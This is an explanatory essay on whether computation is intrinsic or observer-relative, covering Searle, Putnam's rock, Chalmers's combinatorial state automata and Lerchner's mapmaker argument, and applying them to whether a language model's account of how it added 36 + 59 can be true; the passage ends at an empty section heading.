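# Whether language models compute anything intrinsically, and what their words reveal about it

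## What does it mean to say that computation is observer-relative?

Computation is the step-by-step transformation of symbols according to rules, as in long division on paper. People ordinarily think a pocket calculator computes too, but some philosophers think it contains only electrical events, which amount to arithmetic only because people treat certain voltages as digits. These philosophers call computation *observer-relative*, meaning that a thing computes only because someone treats or interprets it in a certain way. An *intrinsic* property, by contrast, is one that a thing has whether or not anyone interprets it, such as a stone's mass.

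The philosopher John Searle gave the view its best-known form in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He was arguing against the theory that the brain is a computer, but his argument also bears on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers routinely claim that a model uses one algorithm rather than another, and models produce text about how they reached an answer. If Searle is right, it is not obvious what would make such statements accurate.

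### Intrinsic and observer-relative features

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, explains the distinction with a screwdriver. Its mass and chemical composition do not depend on what anyone thinks of it, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. As a rough test, Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, asks whether a fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon could have, but a piece of paper could not have been a twenty dollar bill. The test needs an exception for people's attitudes, which also require conscious agents. Someone's belief that a note is money is a fact about that person and does not depend on anyone else's interpretation.

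A fact can be observer-relative without being a matter of opinion. A shopper who thinks a five-euro note is worth fifty euros is mistaken. Searle distinguishes whether a thing depends on people's attitudes for its existence from whether a statement about it can be settled without consulting anyone's taste. "The moon is beautiful tonight" and "earthquakes are bad for real estate values" both describe the world relative to human interests, but nobody could check the first the way an economist could check the second. So even if computation is observer-relative, statements about what a device computes may still be true or false.

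The philosopher John Preston compares computation to currency in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*. Whether a piece of metal or paper is money is an objective matter that depends on whether an accredited person, at a central bank for instance, once gave such pieces that status. Similarly, he argues, a computer's designers matched binary digits to voltages, and given that historical fact, there can be an objective answer to what the machine computes. Preston therefore dislikes the word "observer-relative", since a calculator can add without anyone watching it. The word has stuck, but it does little harm if readers take it to mean that something depends on how people treat it, rather than on whether anyone is observing it.

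In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, Ronald Endicott (1996) criticizes Searle for using "intrinsic" in at least three senses: fixed by lower-level physical properties, definable in physical vocabulary, and really there as opposed to merely "as if". Something can be intrinsic in one of these senses but not another. Physics has no term for a pump, but hearts pump blood whether or not anyone regards them as pumping, and Searle himself counts the pumping as intrinsic. (He denies only that pumping is the heart's *function*, because he thinks talk of functions brings in the value that people place on survival.) So even if physics does not define symbols, it takes a further argument to show that symbols exist only for an interpreter. The third sense, whether something holds regardless of interpretation, is the one that matters for language models.

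### Two theses about symbols

Searle is better known for an earlier argument, which readers often confuse with this one. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has a book of rules in English for which characters to hand back in response to which others, and he can apply the rules by looking only at the characters' shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. In the usual terms, syntax (symbols and the formal rules for handling them) is not sufficient for semantics (what the symbols mean).

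In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that the man in the room, or a computer in his place, really manipulates symbols. He withdrew that assumption in 1990, in a new argument that Endicott notes he repeated almost verbatim in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Searle starts from the standard definition of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing and describes a machine that writes and erases 0s and 1s. Anyone who opens a real computer finds only states that people could treat as 0s and 1s. These states could be in any material, such as positions of cogs, levels of water or, in an example Searle takes from the philosopher Ned Block, the doings of cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody proposes to build one out of pigeons. On the textbook definition,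 a computer only needs states to which symbols can be assigned. Searle infers that the symbols come from the assignment. He writes that we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but that they could function as chairs only relative to someone who used them that way.

He summarizes the difference by saying that the older argument showed that "semantics is not intrinsic to syntax", while the newer one showed that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". *Pancomputationalism* (2025), a critique of the idea that all physical processes are computations, treats physics, syntax and meaning as three levels. It argues that no level determines the one above it, because one physical process can carry out two different computations and one computation can have two different meanings.

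Only Searle's newer thesis bears on what a language model computes. Even if the Chinese room argument succeeds, a system might still run an addition algorithm without understanding what a number is. According to the newer thesis, a machine runs an algorithm only relative to an interpreter. Searle holds that "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, not that it is false, because without an interpreter there is nothing for it to be true or false about. He also claimed, more notoriously, that under the textbook definition of computation the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. He thought a stricter definition could probably block that result, but that his main point would survive.

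Searle made an exception for computation that people carry out consciously. He wrote in *The New York Review of Books* in 2014 that when a person adds 2 + 2, the computation is real and independent of any observer, whereas the same sum on a pocket calculator depends on human interpretation. (The passage appears in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a sceptical post on the blog New Savanna.) His reason, which he had given in 1990, is that a person consciously follows the rules, and that this explains what the person does. If so, a schoolchild who explains how she did a sum can be right about something intrinsic to her, but a machine that prints the same explanation cannot be right in that way, however good its arithmetic is.

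Most of the recent restatements of this claim use it to argue about consciousness. Lerchner, in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), calls symbolic computation a "mapmaker-dependent description" and argues on that basis that AI systems can simulate consciousness without having it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) likewise treats computation as a relation between a system and an observer, and denies that computational structure alone could ground experience. The premise that computation is observer-relative needs an answer even if we set consciousness aside, because it applies to an algorithm for addition as much as to one for feeling pain.

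### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software first cuts the input into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with an integer from a fixed list. The model then looks up a *vector* for each integer, which is a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions and partly by multiplying and otherwise transforming the vector's own numbers. The numbers in the model at one layer as it processes an input are called *activations*.

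After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token on the list, and the scores into probabilities. A selection procedure picks one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the process again with the longer text as input, so what the model has written can affect what it writes next. This repeats until the answer is complete. Many models write intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer.

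The fixed numbers used in the multiplications, called weights, come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text well. Programmers write the training procedure and the general layout of the layers, but not the steps by which the finished model adds two numbers or finishes a rhyme, and nobody knows those steps in advance. *Interpretability* is the field that tries to work them out from the weights and activations.

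A strict follower of Searle would already object to this description because it refers to numbers and multiplication, while a chip contains patterns of electric charge. Most of the dispute about language models, though, is at a higher level, about whether there is a further fact about which algorithm the network runs, even if we grant the numbers.

### From a network to an algorithm

*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system, or a network, and an abstract computation that it carries out. We would ordinarily say that a calculator implements addition, but philosophers disagree about what makes this true. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply to Searle by separating implementation from interpretation. Calling a high voltage in a transistor, a small electronic switch, "1" is a convention. But once engineers have fixed what counts as high, the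 device determines whether the voltage opens a gate or drives the next transistor, whatever we call it. Ma and Kanai hold that implementation consists of causal facts like these. Searle would say that such facts are only physics, and that calling them computation adds an interpretation. Both sides accept that the switching happens, but they disagree about whether it is enough for the device to be computing.

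*Labelling* means choosing which symbol or meaning to assign to a state, and it doesn't change the system's behaviour. *From Maps to Metabolism* gives the simplest case, an electronic gate that performs different logical operations under two labellings. Suppose the gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
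|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Under the first labelling, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Under the second, the voltages are the same but the gate computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

*Grain* is the level of detail at which one distinguishes and groups a system's states. The table above already involves a choice of grain, because real voltages vary continuously and the engineer has sorted them into two groups. Relabelling the gate swaps the names of those groups, while changing the grain would redraw them, for example into low, middle and high. In a language model, one may treat a single activation, a whole layer, or a pattern spread across thousands of activations as a unit, and a pattern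 that is obvious at one grain can be invisible at another.

In an *intervention*, researchers set an internal state to a chosen value and observe what changes downstream. This can distinguish a state that contributes to a result from one that merely accompanies it. For example, a warning light may come on whenever an engine overheats, but unscrewing the bulb does not cool the engine. Researchers can intervene more precisely on a language model than brain scientists can on a brain, because they can overwrite any activation and run the rest of the network from there.

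### A sum and an explanation of it

Suppose a user asks a model for 36 + 59 and the model answers 95. When the user asks how it got there, the model replies that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, wrote down the 5, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a correct way to find the sum, but the model could have reached 95 by a quite different method. What would have to be true of the model for its explanation to be correct?

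In 1990, Searle considered how a computer multiplies six by eight. Perhaps it adds six to itself seven times. To do that, it converts the numerals to binary and follows a simpler procedure, and so on down to a level at which it only writes and erases 0s and 1s. Searle thought that the computation was not an intrinsic fact at any of these levels, because even the 0s at the bottom need somebody to read them. Endicott answers that Searle has misdescribed his opponents. They usually hold that the higher levels are as real as the lower ones, which determine them, and that multiplication depends on an observer no more than the circuit does.

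The claim "I carried the 1" implies that some state inside the model occurs only when the final digits add up to ten or more, and that this state contributes to the first digit of the answer. Researchers could test the second implication by switching the state to the value it has when there is nothing to carry, which should change the answer from 95 to 85. But they would first have to choose a grain, by deciding which of the model's many activations make up the state, and a label, by calling that state a carry.

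The comparison with banknotes works less well here. A central bank gave the note its value, and the calculator's designers matched voltages to digits. The makers of a language model did match integers to tokens, which settles what the model printed, but no one assigned a carry to any of its activations. If the explanation is true, something other than a designer's decision makes it true. The network's causal organisation might be enough, or the truth might also depend on how a researcher later interprets the network. In the second case, two researchers with different interpretations could attribute different ways of adding to the same model, and it is not clear that either would be wrong.

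## Does every physical object implement every computation?

Some philosophers have argued that the usual definition of computation does not let us say even that a language model is adding and the building around it is not. A *triviality argument* concludes that, under a given definition of implementation, nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation. Shagrir (2012) notes in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that this conclusion would threaten computational theories of the mind, since a brain would share its computations with almost everything else. It would also threaten claims about language models, because if a rock carries the 1 too, we learn nothing about a model from the claim that it carried the 1, even if the claim is true.

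### The simple mapping account

The arguments are against a definition of implementation that *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the simple mapping account. The computations are usually *finite-state automata*, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. One example is the cycle of a traffic light from green to amber to red and back to green. On the simple mapping account, a physical system implements an automaton if we can map the system's physical states to the automaton's states so that the physical changes follow the rule. A particular traffic light implements the cycle because we can pair its three lamps with the three states, and the lamps come on in the right order.

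*Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) explains the appeal of this definition. It is clear, and it does not depend on observers, because a suitable mapping exists or not regardless of whether anyone has looked for it. If the definition were adequate, it would already answer Searle, but suitable mappings are too easy to find.

### Putnam's theorem

The philosopher Hilary Putnam helped found the view that mental states are computational states, but he later turned against it. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof and replies to it in detail.

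Putnam makes two physical assumptions. His Principle of Physical Continuity is, roughly, that physical fields such as gravity vary without jumps. His Principle of Noncyclical Behavior is that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. A rock looks the same from one minute to the next, but light and gravity from outside keep reaching it, and some of their sources change steadily, like a clock, so the rock's exact microscopic state never repeats.

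Putnam takes an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and sets out to show that a rock goes through the sequence ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07. He groups all the exact physical conditions the rock passes through in the first minute into state 1, those in the second minute into state 2, and so on up to state 7. Since no exact condition ever repeats, the seven states do not overlap. He then defines the rock as being in state *a* whenever it is in state 1, 3, 5 or 7, and in state *b* whenever it is in state 2, 4 or 6. Finally, he pairs *a* with A and *b* with B.

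| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Broader state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Putnam also wants each state to cause the next, and he uses continuity to argue that it does. Given the rock's state and the conditions at its boundary, he argues, a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's exact condition and how it would change. So the rock's being in *a* determines that it will go into *b*.

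Putnam's method works for any automaton without inputs, over any stretch of time. For an automaton that cycles through three states, he could group the rock's states 1, 4 and 7 as the first, 2 and 5 as the second, and 3 and 6 as the third. The method would also cover the steps of a program that adds 36 and 59. Chalmers thinks some critics misread Putnam when they complain that the definitions of his states change over time. Putnam uses the time only to pick out physical conditions, and whether the rock is in one of them does not depend on the time.

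Anyone who builds such a mapping has to know the automaton's run in advance, because the grouping copies it. The rock therefore doesn't help determine the automaton's next state. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that examples of this kind fail on grounds of computational complexity, the study of how much work a computation takes. That is a good reason not to use a rock as a calculator, but the simple mapping account requires only that a mapping exist, however much work it takes to find.

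### The bucket and the wall

Two less formal arguments rely on how much is going on inside an object. Shagrir describes one from the 1970s, which philosophers attribute to Ian Hinckfuss. Hinckfuss pointed out that, if we categorize its states suitably, a bucket of water sitting in the sun could count as having the functional organization of a human being. (Functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's states, and functionalists hold that having the right pattern is what it takes to have a mind.)

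The other is Searle's claim that a wall implements WordStar because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement any program, including any that the brain runs. Searle did not identify the pattern. Sprevak notes that a typical wall contains more than 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, but one could still reasonably ask for proof that the right pattern is among their movements. Putnam's proof shows how to construct such a pattern, and it works even for small and simple objects.

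### What happened and what would have happened

Chalmers does not rely on the obvious objection to Putnam, that "state 1 or 3 or 5 or 7" is not a real state. He doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude Putnam's. Sprevak points out that accepted physical states, such as having a certain thermal energy, also cover many unconnected microscopic conditions. So do the states of an ordinary computer, which may consist of signals in different components at different places.

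Chalmers objects instead that implementation depends on what would happen as well as on what did happen. If a system implements an automaton in which A leads to B, then it would go into the state paired with B however it came to be in the state paired with A. The rock's changes are not reliable in this way, because Putnam built his mapping from the exact conditions that the rock met between 12:00 and 12:07. If one more photon had hit the rock, or if the sun had been a centimetre further away, the rock might have passed through conditions that the mapping does not cover. Putnam's omniscient being does not answer this objection, because it also knows the conditions at the rock's boundary during the following minute. Chalmers regards this as cheating, since the rock's present state is supposed to determine the next one.

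The rock also fails to implement transitions between states that the automaton never reaches on this run. Suppose the automaton has two such states, C and D, and C leads to D. Putnam's mapping pairs no state of the rock with C, so nothing about the rock makes it true that it would have gone from C to D. Chalmers says the rock reflects only a *trace* of the automaton, the sequence of states on one particular run.

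Putnam had considered a similar complaint and replied that such claims about what would have happened depend on how similar possible worlds are to each other, which is an even vaguer notion than the one he was trying to explain. Chalmers answers that he requires only that the transition be lawful, as gravity is, and that this doesn't depend on comparing worlds. If two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, we would not call it a law.

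### A rock with a clock and a dial

In 1996, Chalmers showed that a rock can meet this requirement if it contains a *clock* and a *dial*. The clock is a part that reliably passes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays in whichever of many positions someone puts it. Many objects already contain both, and a rock that lacks them would gain them if someone put a wristwatch inside it. Many philosophers had thought the requirement was enough to defeat the triviality arguments, and Chalmers had said so in earlier work.

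Suppose an automaton has states A and B that lead to each other, and states C and D that lead to each other. We can pair these states with combinations of clock reading and dial position.

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, but if the dial had been at 2, it would have gone through C, D, C, D. From any combination of dial setting and clock reading, the clock would move the rock to the right next state, even if a stray photon hit it. An automaton with more unreached states only needs more positions on the dial. Chalmers also assumes that the clock never runs out, so that every tick has a successor. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, even under the stricter definition.

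Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to be interesting. Each can only go through a fixed sequence of states until it repeats itself. An automaton with inputs can branch, because its next state depends on its input.

### The same answers by different methods

Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement an automaton that must respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. But he claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. This claim is weaker but just as troubling for anyone who wants to know how a language model reached its answer. Chalmers imagines a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. They behave identically, so if Putnam is right, the first machine also tests for primes, though we would not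 ordinarily say so.

Putnam's own argument for this claim covers only the inputs that the system happened to receive, so it fails for the same reason as before. Chalmers again repairs it, this time by adding an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder might. We can then pair each recorded sequence with the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs, and use a dial to cover the remaining states. The mapping now meets every condition about what would have happened. So the machine that always outputs 0 implements the prime tester, as long as it has a tape recorder and a dial. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks the definition commits us to it.

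A language model already has an input memory, because the software keeps all the text so far and gives it to the model again at every step. Suppose one model adds by carrying, while another has memorized the answer to every two-digit sum. Both give the same answers and keep a record of the question. If each also had a dial, it would implement the other's method under this definition. A user who asked how the model got 95 could then accept any method that gives the right sums.

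### States with parts

Chalmers's solution is to require that a computation's states have parts. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, a state is a list of entries, [S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub>, …, S<sub>n</sub>], and each entry can take several values. A rule determines each entry's next value from the current values of the entries and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each entry corresponds to a separate physical region. The causal relations between the regions must also match the rule for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur on a given run.

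The last step of the carrying method has three entries, one for each of the two tens digits and one for the carry. For 36 + 59 the entries are [3, 5, 1], and the first digit of the answer is 9. A system implements this step only if the digit would have been 8 had the carry been 0 and the 3 and 5 unchanged, and likewise for every other combination of digits and carry. The model that has memorized its sums need not contain any part that meets this condition.

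Chalmers checks whether the tape recorder could get around this requirement. Suppose each of three parts has its own recorder. When an input I arrives, the state [a, b, c] becomes [aI, bI, cI], where aI is the old record a with I added. The first part's next state then depends only on a and I. In most structured computations, however, an entry's next value depends on the other entries too, so the mapping gives wrong results when a is combined with a different b or c. To avoid this, every part would have to record the contents of all the parts, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each record would then at least triple in length at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original length, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe.

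On this account, rocks and walls do not implement complex computations. Chalmers grants that computational descriptions depend on an observer in a weak sense, because most systems implement several automata and people choose the description that suits their purposes. But he holds that whether a system implements a given automaton is objective. Shagrir argues that even theories that avoid universal implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. This could mean that two different accounts of how a language model added two numbers are both correct.

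### Does the stricter definition exclude enough?

Chalmers admits that his definition still counts the impossibly large recording system as an implementation, and he suspects that it needs a further clause requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers use virtual memory, which can store the same variable in different places at different times. But if we drop the requirement, any system that implements an automaton without parts also implements the corresponding automaton with parts, so the tape recorder counts as an implementation again.

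This is a practical problem for interpretability, because a pattern that researchers want to treat as one part of an algorithm may be spread over thousands of activations that also carry other patterns. Researchers who count such patterns as parts have to loosen Chalmers's requirement. A recent theorem addresses how many algorithms a neural network would then count as implementing.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that states with parts do not answer the triviality arguments as easily as Chalmers thought. They disagree partly over what "every combination" means. A value such as "carry = 1" will usually correspond to many different physical states of a region. In Chalmers's view, each of those physical states has to work properly with every physical state that corresponds to a value of another entry. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is too strict, since a system can keep implementing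 the same computation while its parts age. Under Chalmers's requirement, a brain would have to work properly with one part as it was in childhood and the rest as they were in old age. But a weaker requirement is easier to satisfy with complicated, artificial groupings of states. Godfrey-Smith thinks functionalists can still resist the triviality arguments, but only if they revise the popular view that functional descriptions are independent of physical detail. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* likewise proposes a limit on which physical states can implement the same computational state.

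The point about ageing applies less to language models, because their weights do not change while they answer a question. Researchers can also copy the state of one part of a model from a run on one input into a run on another, which is called an *interchange intervention*. So a language model could in principle meet Chalmers's stricter requirement, and researchers could test many of the combinations that the requirement covers.

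Sprevak also denies that Chalmers has blocked the triviality arguments, and says that combinatorial state automata leave out part of what we mean by a method. A Turing machine keeps the data on its tape separate from the control states that determine what happens to it, whereas a combinatorial state automaton lists both as entries without distinguishing them. Sprevak has since argued that the triviality arguments refute the simple mapping account, and that more sophisticated theories can defeat them only by accepting drawbacks.

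### A recording of a language model

Suppose an engineer saves every activation in a model while it works out 36 + 59, and later plays the file back. The playback goes through the same numbers in the same order, so if one of the activations counted as a carry, the recording contains that number too. By Putnam's method, a rock next to the server also goes through a matching sequence of states. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues, against Chalmers, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program.

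But neither the rock nor the recording adds. If the user had typed 36 + 58, the model would have had different activations and, if it can add, would have answered 94, while the recording would still end in 95. In a running model, the numbers at each layer also produce the numbers at the next. If someone overwrites the activation for the carry, the model uses the new value in every calculation downstream. Changing the same number in the recording leaves all the later numbers as they were.

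Some philosophers doubt that unrealized possibilities of this kind could matter to consciousness. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that blocking a connection in an inactive part of the system could not plausibly remove an experience. Even if Maudlin is right, his argument does not apply to algorithms, because "I carried the 1" is partly a claim about what the model would do with other sums.

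Researchers can check such claims by experiment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the entries in Chalmers's automata as variables in a causal model, which specifies how each variable's value depends on the values of others. Intervening on a variable then shows what would have happened if its value had been different.

### Searle's concession

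Searle expected this kind of reply and conceded that a stricter definition could probably block universal implementation. He thought we should respect the view of programmers and engineers that the result is a quirk of Turing's original definitions. He also mentioned unpublished work in which Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali suggested that a more realistic definition would emphasize the causal relations among a program's states, people's ability to program and control the mechanism, and its situation in the real world. Chalmers later worked out the causal part in detail.

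Searle thought such restrictions were "no help" with the deeper problem of who assigns the symbols. Preston therefore separates the argument about symbols from the one about the wall. Chalmers replies that implementation is objective whether or not computational properties are intrinsic to physics. But the electronic gate that computes AND under one labelling and OR under the other meets his conditions under both. Its output depends reliably on its inputs for every combination of voltages, and neither labelling requires an odd grouping of its states.

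## Does computation need someone to assign its symbols?

Causal conditions can exclude the rock and the wall, but nothing in the AND/OR gate settles which of its two groups of voltages to call 1. Searle thought no further causal condition would remove this kind of choice.

### Searle's argument in steps

Preston reconstructs the argument from Searle's 1992 book. In numbered steps, it goes roughly as follows:

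1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as the 0s and 1s on the tape of Turing's machine.
2. Being a symbol is not a physical property, as having a certain mass is.
3. So a physical state is a symbol only if someone treats it as one.
4. So a thing computes only relative to someone who assigns symbols to its states, and nobody could discover that it is intrinsically a computer.

Searle also concluded that 0s and 1s have no causal powers, because they exist only "in the eyes of the beholder" (quoted by White in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*). On this view, a failure to carry a digit cannot explain why a machine got a sum wrong, and only the electronics can. Endicott points out that this claim depends on the argument above and gives that argument no extra support.

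Endicott's complaint that "intrinsic" shifts its meaning applies to the move from step 2 to step 3. Step 2 is plausible if it means that physicists have no term for symbols, but they have no term for pumps either. To reach step 3, Searle needs the stronger claim that symbols don't really exist without an interpreter. Preston agrees that Searle has assumed a false choice between what belongs to physics and what depends on people. He adds that if syntax just means shape, it isn't clear that step 2 is true, since waterfowl flew in V-formations long before there were people to notice.

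Endicott considers other arguments for step 3 and thinks none should trouble a realist about computation. One is that symbols need a reader. A calculator has its user, but a brain would need a little person inside it, which philosophers call a homunculus, to read its symbols. This argument assumes that a symbol must have an interpreter as well as a role in the machine, which is the point in dispute. Another argument is that genuine mental states must in principle be accessible to consciousness, and the symbols of computational psychology are not. Even if that is right, it shows only that these symbols, like a calculator's, are not mental states.

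Endicott also proposes a positive test, by which an assignment of symbols is well supported if it makes sense of the system's behaviour and continues to do so as the system interacts with its surroundings. This would exclude a reading of the wall as WordStar that fails a second later, but it can't settle whether a gate computes AND or OR. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout our description of a circuit, every AND becomes an OR and vice versa, and the new description fits the voltages equally well.

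### Special vocabularies

White accepts that computational descriptions depend on a choice of vocabulary, but denies that this makes them observer-relative. Suppose one description of an object picks out the parts that make it run program P, and another picks out different parts that make it run program Q. We can deduce that the object runs P from the first description, but not from the second. White compares this to Aristotle's remark that a doctor who builds a house does so as a builder, not as a doctor, though how anyone describes the doctor doesn't affect whether the house gets built.

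White finds the same dependence throughout science. Physicists choose to describe gases by pressure, temperature and volume, and this choice sorts the possible arrangements of molecules into groups. They can use such groups to explain why an ice cube melts, but it melts whatever anyone knows about it. The genetic code is closer to symbols, because triplets of bases in coding DNA stand for amino acids. Nothing about a triplet requires it to stand for one amino acid rather than another, but cells follow the code without anybody reading it.

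These examples show that step 3 does not follow from the need for a special vocabulary. They help less with the gate, because in each example one vocabulary works better than the alternatives. A physicist who grouped the molecules badly could not predict the melting, and a cell that followed a different code would build different proteins. But two people who disagree about whether the gate is an AND gate or an OR gate will still agree about every voltage.

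Preston thinks roughly this part of Searle's argument survives. By calling the assignment arbitrary, he means only that there are several options and that it does not matter which we choose. He accepts that the options are limited, as Searle did when he said that not just any circuitry can serve as an AND gate. Designers have to match a device's states with digits before it computes, but a kidney does not need biologists to assign anything to it in order to be a kidney. Preston therefore denies that computation is an intrinsic property of machines, though he insists that machines literally compute. He also warns that scientists who say a natural system computes have extended the concept of computation, not discovered a new instance of it.

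Preston requires someone to assign symbols only at a ground level, where engineers match voltages to binary digits. He doesn't say that somebody must also assign a meaning to each higher-level step. Once the digits are fixed, it seems a programmer could discover that an undocumented program sorts its input by repeatedly swapping neighbours, even if its author never thought of it that way. A trained network also runs on chips with a ground-level assignment, but nobody designed its method of adding. Preston's argument doesn't settle whether researchers could discover that method in the same way.

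### The mapmaker

The most discussed recent version of Searle's argument is Alexander Lerchner's paper *The Abstraction Fallacy*. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that the paper was downloaded 28,304 times in its first six weeks, and that Lerchner says it does not represent his employer's views.

Lerchner starts from the standard definition of implementation, in which a physical system goes from state *p* to state *p′*, a computation goes from *A* to *A′*, and a mapping *f* connects them, so that *f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p′*) = *A′*. He thinks *A* is a concept, such as red, which a living creature forms by extracting what its experiences of red have in common, and *f* is an association in the mind of whoever has the concept. In his view, then, the machine contains only the physical states. Lerchner calls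 the creature that supplies *A* and *f* a *mapmaker*, because "observer" suggests someone who merely looks on. He concludes that computation cannot produce consciousness, because there is no computation until a conscious mapmaker exists.

Lerchner's premise about computation rests on a distinction between *discretization* and *alphabetization*. Discretization is a physical process. For example, a transistor settles at five volts and stays there despite small disturbances, whether or not anyone interprets it. Alphabetization is the assignment of such stable states to a finite set of symbols, which Lerchner thinks only a mapmaker can do. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is physically real but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol. He infers that what happens in the computation depends entirely on the mapmaker's rules and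 not on the physics.

That inference is too strong. A mapmaker can choose *f* but not whether *f*(*p′*) equals *A′*. If an engineer assigns digits to the voltages of a badly wired adder, it will give wrong sums under that assignment, even if she intends it to add correctly. *A* also doesn't have to be anyone's concept. For the gate, it is one of two distinct values in the definition, which doesn't mention experience. Lerchner could reply that somebody had to think of the definition, but somebody also had to think of the concept of mass, and objects have mass whether or not anyone has that concept.

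### One voltage trace, several readings

Lerchner argues that physics does not fix the computation, using an imagined device that steps through a series of stable voltages. Under one mapping from voltages to symbols, the sequence is a melody. Under others, it is the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices or, if the symbols have a different granularity, "coherent noise". Nothing in the voltages favours one of these readings over the others.

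The readings involve more than one kind of choice. An observer can turn a melody into share prices just by replacing each note with a price, and can turn it upside down just by replacing each note with another, so that every rise in pitch becomes an equal fall. Playing it backwards takes more than replacing notes. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat, so the device might produce 1, 1, 1 and 2 volts. Backwards, the phrase is an E flat and three Gs, so 1 volt would have to mean E flat the first time and G the next two. No fixed assignment of notes to voltages allows that, so the observer must either read the voltages in reverse order or let the meaning of a voltage change over time. The noise reading changes which voltages count as the same, and so changes the grain.

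The example is also unusually favourable to Lerchner because it concerns a single run of a device that isn't connected to anything. Ma and Kanai accept that one run doesn't settle which computation a device performs, but they reply, as Chalmers did to Putnam, that a mechanism's responses to other inputs limit which descriptions fit it.

### Lerchner's replies

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner anticipates the objection that his account puts a homunculus in the brain to read its symbols. He answers that the mapmaker is the whole organism, which does not choose where to divide up its environment because its metabolism filters the continuous world into discrete states. But this grants that a physical system can sort the world into discrete states without an outside reader, so Lerchner needs a reason why a machine could not do the same. His reason is that organisms have experiences and machines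 do not, but his account of computation was meant to help establish that difference.

He also considers the reply that neural networks differ from older programs because they work with continuous vectors rather than symbols. He points out that, in practice, a chip can store each number in a vector only as one of a finite set of values, so the vectors consist of symbols too. His argument would also apply to chips with truly continuous states. The angle of a clock's hands varies continuously, yet he thinks the clock tells the time only because people map angles to hours. In his view, anyone who identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" has already alphabetized it. If he is right, the terms researchers use to describe a network's internal workings presuppose a mapmaker.

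### States sorted by the mechanism

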